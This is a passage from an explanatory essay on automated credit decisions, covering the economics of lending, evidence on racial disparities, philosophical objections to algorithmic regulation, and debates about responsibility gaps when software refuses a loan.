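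HIIG's interviews suggest that the people who do have discretion often work with little information. No individual or institution had a complete view of the process, and some employees were unsure whether their bank's software followed fixed rules or used AI. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much. Interviews cannot measure how often reviewers catch real errors, which requires experiments.

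The last step is the letter telling the applicant the decision. Applicants often have little idea why a lender refused them, according to HIIG. United States law requires an adverse-action notice to give specific reasons, so a lender there must be able to extract them from its model before it can lawfully send a refusal.

### The case for automating

Deciding every personal or small-business loan by hand can wipe out much of what the lender earns on it, according to the Egyptian business outlet EnterpriseAM, which cites a World Bank Group note. If the lender in the example spent 50 euros of staff time on each loan, its expected profit would fall to 150 − 2,000*p*, and it would make money only on borrowers with a default probability below 7.5%. Borrowers between 7.5% and 10% are worth lending to only if the assessment costs less. For them, the realistic alternative to an automated decision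 may be no loan.

Automation may also help people lenders know little about. According to estimates in an IMF article on the morality of debt, nearly 10% of people in the United Kingdom and nearly 15% in the United States have a thin credit file or none. Traditional scorecards rate such applicants badly or cannot rate them, though some would be good borrowers. A model that can use rent or telephone payments may find them. The article notes that more accurate models also raise borrowing costs for some people, who used to get better terms because lenders could not tell how risky they were. It also questions whether lenders should use data that people shared for quite different purposes, such as on dating apps.

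Software is also faster and more consistent than a person, giving two applicants with identical data the same answer regardless of the day or time. But it repeats mistakes just as consistently, so a badly chosen rule affects everyone who applies, whereas a prejudiced officer harms only the applicants he or she handles.

Vendors make much larger claims. Synapse Analytics, an Egyptian company that supplies software to more than 50 institutions, told EnterpriseAM that its clients approve up to five times more customers with 40% fewer bad loans than before. "Up to" describes the best result. The company is also comparing its clients before and after they bought its product, and other things at those lenders presumably changed too.

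### Does automation make lending fairer?

The argument about prejudice is the easiest to test, because American mortgage lenders must report detailed data on applicants. Many of these lenders also pass most of the credit risk on to government-backed institutions. Two of these institutions, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, charge for that risk largely by a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the home. Two borrowers in the same cell therefore cost the lender the same for credit risk, so a difference between their interest rates needs another explanation.

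Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this kind of comparison in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than others of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated that this cost minority borrowers more than 450 million dollars a year.

FinTech lenders (firms that lend mainly through software) had gaps similar to those at other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turned into securities. Their gaps were smaller only on some mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured, namely those issued in 2009–2015 and refinancing loans in 2018–2019. A 2019 draft of the study reported that FinTech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders, but the published article does not support a general figure like this. The gaps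 may persist partly because software that never meets a borrower can still set higher prices for people who are less likely to shop around.

The evidence on approvals is more favourable. Bhutta and colleagues studied confidential records of applications from 2018 and 2019, when lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Most of the difference disappeared once they accounted for credit scores, debts, other risk factors and the automated system's recommendation. An unexplained gap of about 2 percentage points remained for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

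Even the remaining gap may overstate unequal treatment. The lenders that were least strict with white applicants had almost no unexplained gap, while stricter lenders had larger gaps. Lenders would be expected to produce this pattern if they were reacting to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. The journal version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), also concludes that unobserved risk factors explain at least part of the gap.

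Bhutta and colleagues credit lenders' better compliance with fair-lending law, rather than automation, for the fall from 8 points to 2, and they found no clear evidence that FinTech lenders had smaller gaps. They also tested for something narrower than Bartlett and colleagues did, which was whether lenders treat people with the same risk factors differently because of race. This excludes the effect of rules that apply to everyone but hurt one group more, which can be large. For example, the government-backed systems are not allowed to use race, yet they recommend Black applicants for approval less often, and those applicants' credit scores are on average more than 40 points lower.

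The best evidence that automation can remove officers' prejudice comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered American businesses federally guaranteed loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve but bore almost no risk. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary of the early results, reports that Black-owned firms were least likely to get their loans from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement probably mattered most. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that these firms borrowed mainly from automated FinTech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. That pattern could reflect where the owners applied, but this is a less likely explanation for why traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating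 their own procedures.

The lenders in that programme did not have to predict who would repay, so we can learn about automated processing from the study but little about credit scores. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) is a better source on scores. It compares models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Alcarva measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Alcarva measures disparity by dividing the approval rate of a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position, by the rate for other applicants.

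| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the lender approved 60 in every 100 other applicants, it would approve about 40 in 100 from the disadvantaged group under the simple model and 35 under the neural network, which was the more accurate of the two. Neither model used sensitive characteristics directly.

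Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model cannot easily predict an applicant's group from its output. It gave the lender a model that was more accurate than the simple one, with much less disparity between groups. The result comes from one lender's data, and the method requires data on who belongs to the disadvantaged group, which many lenders do not record. Still, it suggests that part of the disparity depends on how the lender designs the model, as it does on where the lender sets the cut-off.

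Language models raise the problem in a different form because they can pick up associations with race from their training text. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes an experiment at Lehigh University in which leading commercial models assessed loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Developers have since replaced those models, so the experiment cannot show how current ones would behave, but it is a reason to test them.

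### Who still approves loans in 2026?

Banks automated decisions in clear-cut consumer cases without modern AI. HIIG found that the usual systems in Germany follow rigid if-then rules and that adaptive AI was not yet widely used to assess borrowers. Analysts still decided the unclear cases, which were marked yellow. HIIG's interviews show how the work is divided but not how many applicants a person considers, because HIIG does not give the share of applications marked yellow.

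Most of the agents that lenders announced in 2026 do less than their names suggest. In July, New Silver (2026), an American company that lends to property investors, launched an "AI Assisted Underwriting agent". The agent takes under a minute to check each document that a client uploads against the application. The chief executive said that the company had turned underwriting into an "automated pipeline", but he described document review, and the company did not claim that the agent approves loans. The company expected faster approvals and a better-performing portfolio, but gave no results for either.

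In October 2026 EnterpriseAM reported that Klivvr, an Egyptian financial technology company, expects to let AI agents make underwriting decisions soon without any human approval. Other Egyptian firms in the same report use software for narrower jobs. The lender MNT-Halan, for instance, uses a tool to identify which overdue loans its staff should chase each month.

Some of the reluctance is about who would take the blame. Todd Wilcox, the chief executive of HSBC Egypt, said that if a bank failed, it would be hard to defend this to depositors by pointing to an AI model's judgement. "The buck stops with me and my team," he told a business forum. He was talking about large corporate loans, where one bad decision can be ruinous. A lender that makes thousands of small loans expects a certain number to default and has less reason to worry about any one of them, so his argument mostly doesn't apply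 to consumer credit.

Corporate lenders may be automating more than they intend. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to copy figures out of financial statements. The tool later begins flagging possible breaches of loan conditions, and then drafting parts of the credit memo. Managers come to rely on its alerts, and borrowers' risk ratings begin to move with its output. A committee still approves every loan, but nobody has updated the credit policy or checked the tool as part of the underwriting process. The model-risk guidance that US regulators revised in April 2026 would give American banks limited help because it expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, although other supervisory rules may still apply.

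## What are the objections to algorithmic regulation?

Many critics doubt that a lender should let software decide whether to grant a loan, even if the software makes processing cheaper and predictions better. Their concern is legitimacy, meaning whether someone with power over other people is entitled to use that power in a particular way.

The machine learning textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that the question of legitimacy comes before the question of whether a system favours one group over another. For instance, making facial analysis equally accurate for every race does little for people if a government uses it to oppress them. The chapter also explains that private firms need legitimacy because the more power a firm has over people, the more they will look for ways to resist it, such as going to court, if they think it has no right to use that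 power.

### Yeung's list

In a 2018 article, Yeung drew concerns about the legitimacy of algorithmic regulation from four fields: regulatory governance, law, surveillance studies, and critical data studies, which examines how people produce data and whose interests the data serve. In a 2019 chapter on fully automated decisions, *Why Worry about Decision-Making by Machine?*, she sorted the worries by source into those about the decision process, those about its outputs, and those about the use of predictions to personalise services.

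Yeung discusses five objections to the process:

- no human being is able to take responsibility for the decision;
- the person affected cannot participate, receive a fair procedure or contest the result;
- the inputs or the algorithm are unlawful or unfairly discriminatory;
- the system is opaque, and nobody explains it or gives reasons;
- the treatment is dehumanised.

Her objections to the outcome are that decisions may be wrong, that they may be biased and therefore unjust, and that systems may imitate human traits and emotional responses. The last objection would apply to the refused loan if a chatbot had apologized when it delivered the news.

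Separating process from outcome matters most when the result is right. If the woman would have defaulted, the lender made no error in refusing her, but she still had no chance to reply. A careful officer could also hear her out, explain everything, and still be wrong about her.

Some lending errors can be corrected, such as when a credit bureau mixes up two women's records or a model estimates a 12% risk of default for a group in which only 8% default. But even if the records and the 12% estimate are accurate, 88 of every 100 applicants rejected at that risk would have repaid, and they could truthfully say that the lender turned away a good borrower. A human underwriter with the same information could not have picked out those 88 either.

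### Being able to argue back

Many lawyers object chiefly that the woman cannot answer the decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision with serious effects on a person is legitimate only if that person can contest it.
2. To contest it, she must be able to learn the reasons and answer them before somebody who can change the result.
3. An automated decision gives her neither the reasons nor such a person.
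4. An automated decision with serious effects is therefore illegitimate.

The demand that people be able to contest every serious decision is easier to defend when a government makes the decision than when a lender does. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, on whose work the textbook chapter draws, observe that the law often requires governments to have good reasons because people have nowhere else to go. Companies are often free to decide badly, and in theory a competitor with better methods will take their customers. That argument is reasonable for a loan of 5,000 euros as long as the next lender looks at different information. If the next lender buys the same score from the same bureau, it will also judge the applicant on another woman's unpaid telephone bill, and competition will not help her. The chapter adds that few people would tolerate a lender who decided by tossing a coin, even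 if applicants could easily go to another lender, because it would show no respect for what they have at stake.

What counts as a reason depends on what she wants to dispute. She might want to correct a fact, such as the telephone bill, or add something the form left out, such as a new job that starts on Monday. Or she might think the 580 cutoff is too strict for everyone. The letter could truthfully say "your score was below 580", but that wouldn't help her with any of these disputes.

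Forms can exclude relevant facts in absurd ways. The chapter describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-paid caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that a patient had none, because the patient was an amputee. Someone deciding the case after meeting the patient would have seen the problem immediately.

Challenging the cut-off itself requires a different kind of reason. Creel and Hellman argue that a decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent or because nothing justifies the rule behind it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent, but has no good reason for the choice. The lender applies its cut-off consistently and has a reason for it, which is expected profit, so the cut-off is not arbitrary in either sense. The woman may still think this reason gives too little weight to her interests.

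AUSPUBLAW, an Australian blog on public law, lists as an open question whether source code and training data could satisfy a duty to give reasons. An expert could use them to reconstruct how the software reached 571, but the woman would not learn from them which record to dispute or why an unpaid telephone bill should count against someone who wants a loan.

Defenders of automation reply that people are opaque too. An officer who disliked the woman's accent might not have admitted it even to himself, and he could have written a respectable reason in the letter. The textbook chapter answers that in lending, as in hiring and admissions, software usually replaces a bureaucracy's rules and procedures rather than one person's private judgement. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and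 prone to bias. Others can check a written reason even if it doesn't describe what the officer was thinking. On this view, people's opacity is a reason to ask software for explanations too.

The argument is weakest where it claims that an automated decision gives the applicant neither reasons nor anyone to address. A scorecard can produce a more exact list of reasons than most officers could, because it assigns points to each fact. A lender could also use software to sort all the applications but have complaints handled by an employee who can see the bureau's records, hear new facts and change the result. The woman could then contest her refusal even though no person made it.

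Appeals may still correct few errors. Suppose a lender refuses 500 applicants, 10 of them because of a wrong record, and only one of those 10 asks for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only that one error. The lender could find more by sending every refused applicant the records that lowered her score, so that she doesn't have to guess whether a complaint is worthwhile.

Reviewers may also introduce mistakes of their own. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more errors. This objection is stronger when a reviewer looks at the same data as the model and guesses a different risk, since estimating risk from that data is what the model does best. It is weaker when the reviewer is settling a fact, for example by comparing two dates of birth.

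A human hearing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. According to the textbook chapter, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years, based on flawed accounting software. A criminal trial gives a person about as full a chance to argue back as any legal system provides, but the postmasters also needed courts that were willing to doubt the computer.

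### Does respect require a human judge?

The argument about appeals assumes that a correct decision, properly explained, would leave the woman with nothing to complain about. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), disagrees, at least about decisions with very high stakes. She argues that something is lost even if software always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Her argument has these steps:

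1. People owe one another recognition respect, which is philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
2. When someone such as a judge or doctor makes a life-changing decision about a person in their charge, this respect requires a human being to endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will do to her life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
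3. Software cannot bear that weight, and neither does an employee who merely passes on its output.
4. Leaving such decisions to software therefore fails to respect the person, even when the result is correct.

Susienka distinguishes this loss from a responsibility gap because it can occur even when nothing has gone wrong. She also thinks that people who hand over their decisions lose practice at questioning. Having to impose a harsh sentence in person may lead a judge to question the law behind it, and a judge who reads out a computer's answer has less occasion to do so.

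Susienka's argument probably does not cover the refused loan. She expects the decisions most in need of protection to concern liberty, health and relationships, and she wants the public to settle the exact boundary. A lender also owes a stranger who applies online no duty of care comparable to a doctor's duty to a patient. A bank deciding whether to repossess a family's home comes closer, because the stakes are higher and the two sides already have a relationship.

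Human decisions often fail her test too. The loan officer who sent the refusal did not endorse it, and neither would a clerk who scored two hundred files a day from a printed points table. If recognition respect requires someone to consider what a decision will do to the affected person's life, much ordinary administration has never provided it. Susienka can accept this and say that judges and doctors should not become more like clerks. But then her argument supports human attention to a case, which a rule requiring only a human signature would not secure.

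Personal attention also let some bankers turn away minorities, and Susienka concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment may reasonably prefer a machine. This suggests giving people a right to ask for a human decision rather than banning automated ones.

Her complaint about statistics is less convincing. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", and that a person deserves a judgement about her own case. The 12% does describe a group, but a caseworker who approves a mortgage for parents on leave also relies on a generalisation, that such parents usually return to work. People and models both rely on similar cases. The caseworker's advantage is that he can consider facts nobody thought to put on the form, which mainly improves accuracy.

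Approvals raise a further difficulty. If a machine's decision denies respect regardless of its content, an applicant with a score of 591 whose loan is approved automatically within a minute has suffered the same indignity as the woman at 571. Few borrowers would see it that way. Perhaps they are wrong, or perhaps people mostly resent being refused with nobody to answer for the decision. In that case, a proper explanation and appeal would meet much of the complaint in consumer lending. An explanation and appeal seem inadequate for a life sentence, and Susienka's argument is most persuasive there.

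### Steering without rules

Systems that keep adjusting how they treat each person raise a political objection, because there may be no stable rule to discuss. A single refusal at least applies a rule that the person refused could in principle learn and argue about.

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Algocracy as Hypernudging* (2017), uses "algocracy" for the use of data-mining and predictive analytics to constrain and control behaviour. His argument, which he first made in an earlier paper, has four steps:

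1. In a liberal democracy, governance is legitimate only if people can take part in it and challenge it.
2. Algorithmic systems are likely to be opaque and too complex for people to understand.
3. People will therefore be subject to these systems without any meaningful part in creating or controlling them.
4. The spread of such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of governance.

Danaher considered several ways of resisting or accommodating these systems and concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. He then found that Yeung had reached a similar conclusion through the idea of a nudge, which steers people by changing how a choice appears to them. In the best-known example, an employer enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and many more of them save. The employer forbids nothing and relies on most people leaving the default alone.

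An ordinary nudge is the same for everybody and changes slowly. In Danaher's account, Yeung calls the algorithmic version a *hypernudge*, in which software finds patterns in the data that no person could see and continually rearranges each individual's options in real time. Suppose a lender's app learns that one customer tends to borrow late in the evening on the last Thursday before payday, when the form already shows the largest amount. The app can then present that form at that time. Another customer sees something else, and neither knows what the other sees.

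Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who developed the theory of nudging, defend it by arguing that no way of presenting a choice is neutral, so it might as well encourage something good, and that people remain free to refuse. Both arguments are weaker for the lending app. Workers and journalists can examine and criticise a pension default because there is only one, but the app presents the choice differently to each customer. A customer is also hardly free to resist an influence she cannot detect. Critics of nudging add that whoever designs the choice may not have people's interests at heart, and the lender plainly wants to sell loans.

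It is less clear how well hypernudging works. Ulbricht and Yeung report that Noemi Festic studied people's everyday use of online services and found that they do not blindly follow algorithmic recommendations. But only a few were aware of the risks and had developed ways of coping with them, so the finding is not very reassuring about the customer with the app.

The writer Evgeny Morozov raised a related objection to O'Reilly's proposal in 2014. He argued that government by feedback manages the effects of social problems and neglects their causes, which should be the concern of politics. For example, a lending system can reduce defaults to its target by refusing more poor applicants, but its data do not show why so many people need to borrow for a broken boiler, and its target gives nobody a reason to find out. Ulbricht and Yeung cite a 2019 report in which Philip Alston, then the United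 Nations expert on extreme poverty, described how digital tools helped to dismantle welfare states while supporters of the tools spoke of modernisation. In such cases, a government presents a political choice as a technical improvement.

Another objection concerns the rule of law. Mireille Hildebrandt's *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) distinguishes law from regulation, and code-driven regulation from data-driven regulation. The line of code that compares a score with 580 executes a rule that somebody wrote, but the model behind the score derives its weights from past loans, and nobody wrote or debated those weights as rules. The distinction between law and regulation matters because regulation can succeed without anyone's agreement, whereas under the rule of law people can dispute what a rule means before a court that the rule-maker does not control.

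Hildebrandt asks whether software that predicts legal outcomes should count as law or as regulation. Suppose an agency settles claims according to a model's forecast of what judges would decide. Even excellent forecasts are based on past judgments, and if people stop going to court there will be no new judgments. On the same point, Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that every statement of what the law requires in a free society also raises the question of whether people should obey it, which a prediction cannot settle.

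This objection doesn't fit the refused loan well. It is much more serious for a cardholder whose credit limit a model has just cut, because she never saw the standard the model applied, and that standard may change within days.

Politics and law can still constrain continuous adjustment. A central bank, O'Reilly's own example, adjusts its policy as data arrive, but others set its goal and it publishes its decisions. A legislature could require lenders to disclose what changes a credit limit, give notice before cutting it, or stop offering loans when customers are vulnerable. People cannot follow every calculation, as Danaher rightly argues, but they can debate the goal and the limits on the system if these are public. Much of the threat he describes therefore comes from secrecy, which is easier to reduce than complexity.

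### A right to a better machine

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which deals mainly with decisions by public authorities, examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in participating and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harmful side effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He would limit machines to decisions the technology can handle, which in practice means frequent decisions with enough past data to make good predictions.

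Huq also argues that the contrast between human and machine is less sharp than it looks, because people choose the data and design the system. He suggests that critics are really objecting to *when* people are involved. The loan example fits this closely, because people settled the outcome before the woman could speak to them.

Preferring human judgement can lead to worse decisions. Huq recalls that Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes, then dropped it under pressure from residents. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower success rate. Huq also retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly led to an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, being denied housing assistance. One conscientious employee investigated and found the error. Taylor's case supports giving people access to someone who will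 investigate, but it does not show that this person should have made the first decision.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, about 12% of the borrowers it gives a 12% chance of default should go on to default. Huq evidently means more than this, since he wants the right to address privacy, discrimination and fair procedure, but the statistical definition is a useful test of the idea.

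Calibration would protect the woman from a model that systematically exaggerated the risk of people like her, but not from the mixed-up records. Suppose that among 100 applicants with a score of 571, 98 have accurate files and a 12% risk of default, while 2 have another person's debts on file and a true risk of 5%. The group's expected default rate is 11.9%. An auditor who compared this with the model's 12% would pass the model, and the two applicants with the wrong debts on file would still have no loan.

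A lender also has trouble checking calibration below its own cut-off, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could test this by approving some of them at random. At the expected loss of 40 euros per loan worked out earlier, a sample of 100 would cost about 4,000 euros. That is a modest sum for a large lender, but no lender has an obvious commercial reason to spend it if business is going well.

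The audits in Huq's proposal can reveal errors that affect a whole group and that no single applicant could notice. But because these audits measure averages, they are unlikely to reveal that a debt attributed to one applicant is not hers. The applicant can notice that error herself and use a right of appeal to contest it.

### Which objections are really about machines?

Any objection that would apply equally to the clerk with the printed points table is an objection to bureaucracy in general, not to algorithms in particular. The table below applies this test to Yeung's objections.

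| Objection | Does it apply to the clerk? | Could better design meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody able to take responsibility | Yes, if the clerk may not depart from the table | Only if the organisation gives a named person real authority |
| No chance to contest | Yes | Largely, with open records and a reviewer who can change the result |
| Unlawful or unfair inputs | Yes | Partly, because permitted facts can stand in for forbidden ones |
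| No reasons | No, the clerk can point to the table | Often, with a simpler model or a reliable method of extracting reasons |
| Dehumanised treatment | Yes | Partly, but some people will want a person to decide |
| Wrong decisions | Yes | Yes for bad records and bad estimates, no for good borrowers in a risky group |
| Biased results | Yes | Partly, through the choice of model and cut-off |
| Imitation of human feeling | No | Yes, by leaving it out |
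| Hypernudging | No, a clerk could not do it at this speed or scale | Partly, if the law limits what the system may pursue |
| Mass monitoring through data | Only on a small scale | Partly, by collecting less |

Most of these objections also apply to human clerks, but software repeats each mistake for every applicant. According to the textbook chapter, programmers may also have to settle questions that the policy left vague, which gives them unintended power over policy.

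Meeting one objection can make another harder to meet. A lender that wants to give exact reasons might choose a simple model and accept worse predictions. In Alcarva's comparison, the simple model was less accurate than the neural network but produced a smaller gap between groups. A lender using it could have given clearer reasons and reduced the disparity, but would have had more defaults. The debiased model was more accurate than the simple one and produced less disparity, but its decisions might have been harder to explain to the woman at 571.

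## Can automation leave nobody responsible?

One of Yeung's objections to automated decisions is that no human can take responsibility for them. The clerk, the engineers, the risk team, the senior manager and the officer all contributed to the refusal of the loan, and each could blame someone else. This may only mean that it is hard to find out who is responsible, but some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for what certain machines do.

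### Four barriers in one refusal

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computing was eroding accountability. She feared that harms nobody answered for would become more common. She adopted Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly or carelessly, and she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated her account of them for machine learning.

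The barrier of "many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to tell who is to blame. The person closest to the harm often did not make the decision, just as the officer who signed the woman's letter had no say in the result. Machine learning adds more people, because developers often build on a model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing harm through these layers is a solvable technical problem. They are probably right in the loan case, because the vendor's documentation, the bureau's file and the minutes of the risk team's spring meeting would show who chose what. A regulator can demand these papers, although the woman cannot.

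"Bugs" are errors of modelling, design or coding that developers present as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. Someone at the bureau might describe the other woman's telephone bill as a glitch to be expected in a database of millions. That is a poor excuse, because comparing two dates of birth would have caught the mistake. The excuse can also weaken over time, since an error that was once unavoidable becomes careless when better tools for finding it become available.

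Errors of prediction, such as refusing the many applicants at a 12% risk of default who would have repaid, are harder to classify. Cooper and colleagues observe that many experts would call such errors a feature of machine learning. They imagine a skin-cancer detector that was 94% accurate in tests. Its developers can reasonably say that they expected some wrong diagnoses, but if accuracy later drops well below 94%, they may blame a bug when the cause is their own neglect. Similarly, the risk team cannot avoid turning away some good borrowers, but it chose roughly how many when it set the cut-off. It can answer for that number, and for whether anyone has recently checked that the 12% estimate is still accurate.

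The first barrier the woman would meet is probably that people blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. "The system refused you" correctly describes the cause, but it tends to end the conversation, because people who have found one explanation for an injury look less hard for others.

Her last barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies sell software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, often in terms that the customer accepts with a click. The vendor's contract might state that the lender uses the scores at its own risk. A court might enforce that clause, but the vendor would still bear some moral responsibility if it knew that its model misjudged people with short credit histories and sold it anyway.

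These barriers mostly hide people who do bear some responsibility. Cooper and colleagues attribute them to how companies produce and sell software, which companies could change.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the stronger claim that with some machines nobody is responsible. He started with how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, an operating manual specifies what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it.

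A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement, because it changes its own rules and no manual can specify the result. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators learn from the flow of passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevators' settings had changed many times since installation. It also could not have removed every such error in advance, because these systems learn by trial and error.

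His argument can be put in three steps:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act otherwise.
2. Nobody, whether manufacturer, programmer or operator, can foresee or control what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for what it does.

Matthias adds that society cannot simply give up these machines, because fixed programs are not good enough for tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. He therefore expects the gap to widen.

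### How much must a person foresee?

Whether somebody "knew the relevant facts" depends on how one describes the harm. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle with shopping bags on its handlebars. In *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)* (2018), the draft of her Council of Europe study, Yeung doubts that the developers could have foreseen that the car would mistake the woman for another vehicle. But they could have foreseen that it would sometimes misclassify an unusually shaped object, and that somebody might die as a result.

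Ordinary blame does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact harm, so a developer is not cleared by saying that nobody did, even though this is nearly always true. Someone who throws bottles off a balcony is to blame for hitting a cyclist, even if he had only thought about pedestrians. In the loan case, nobody at the bureau foresaw that this woman would be linked to that telephone bill, but anyone there could have foreseen that the bureau would sometimes confuse two people with the same name.

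People also foresee more as they gain experience. Yeung mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn conversation from Twitter users and quickly began to repeat their anti-Semitic abuse. Its developers did not expect this, though she thinks one could argue that they should have. If a company had released a similar chatbot a year later, it could not have claimed to be surprised by the same behavior.

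Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He writes that a manufacturer may know that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but that this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He is right that a known error rate doesn't make anyone to blame for each error, since the rate may be low enough to accept. But the people who accept it must justify doing so, and if they can't, they are to blame for taking the risk.

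### Who had control?

The premise about control holds for each single output but much less for the machine as a whole. An engineer cannot predict where a learning elevator will be at 9.40 on Tuesday, but could add a fixed rule that no passenger waits longer than five minutes, whatever the software has learned. Developers can also test a system under unusual conditions, stop it from learning once it is in use, or switch it off. A lender that cannot read a neural network can still rerun an application with one entry changed and see whether the result changes.

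Above all, the lender decides whether to use such a system. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of the crash, but people blame him for starting the car. Likewise, a lender that knowingly uses an unpredictable system is responsible for that choice. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and suggests that there may have been no safer system to sell.

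Lenders usually have a safer system available. Scorecards still work, and the simple statistical model in Alcarva's comparison was almost as accurate as the neural network. A lender may have good reasons to want the extra accuracy, but it cannot claim that it had no alternative.

This reply does not close the gap completely. Suppose a lender tests its system thoroughly, monitors the results and stops using it at the first sign of trouble, but the system still causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen before. The lender's decision to use the system was reasonable, so we can't find fault by looking back at that decision. In that case Matthias's conclusion seems correct.

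It would also be correct about many accidents that involve no learning machine. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Some philosophers accept that automation creates gaps but see little reason to worry about them, a position described in the handbook chapter *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. That seems too relaxed if companies can create gaps on purpose. A lender, for example, would have a reason to prefer the system it understood least if unpredictability were a complete excuse.

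### Responsibility without a guilty employee

A company can be to blame even when none of its employees is. Suppose the lender's complaints staff know that a dozen refused applicants have disputed records from the same bureau. The risk team knows how strongly the score depends on those records, and a purchasing manager knows that another bureau sells more accurate ones. Each does their job properly, but none can see the whole problem. The lender has all the facts and the power to act on them, but it has organised its departments so that nobody puts the facts together.

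Philosophers disagree about whether a company can itself be morally responsible. Philip Pettit argues that it can if its procedures allow it to form judgements and act on them. Manuel Velasquez argues that only people act, so moral responsibility always belongs to individuals. The lender can do most of what the woman would want from a responsible party, such as explaining the refusal, correcting her file and reorganising its departments. But it cannot feel guilty, and shareholders or customers who did nothing wrong would bear the cost of any fine. The senior managers who designed the departments may also deserve some blame, which a fine on the company could hide.

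Another reply is that people should sometimes *take* responsibility for things that were not their fault. The philosopher Trystan Goetze defends this view in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may have been unable to foresee or prevent it. Others would not blame them as if they had thrown the stone, but would expect them to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze calls the relationship behind this duty *moral entanglement*. Being a parent is part of who they are, and nobody can say exactly how far their own conduct shaped the child's.

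On Goetze's account, the people who develop and run a loan system are entangled with it through their professional roles, so they should explain its decisions, apologise for its errors and repair them. If nobody can explain its decisions, they should replace it. Nyholm and Lang similarly argue that people involved with medical AI whose workings nobody can follow should voluntarily accept some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. They also argue that using such systems in healthcare would then be permissible.

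Taking responsibility would help the woman, who probably cares more about getting her file corrected than about whose fault it was. But a company that accepts responsibility voluntarily can stop when it becomes expensive. The most conscientious person may have the least power. If the loan officer apologises for the 571 but cannot change it, the lender has lost nothing, and the woman may think the refusal was his doing.

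### When the nearest person gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officer's position a *moral crumple zone*. This person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

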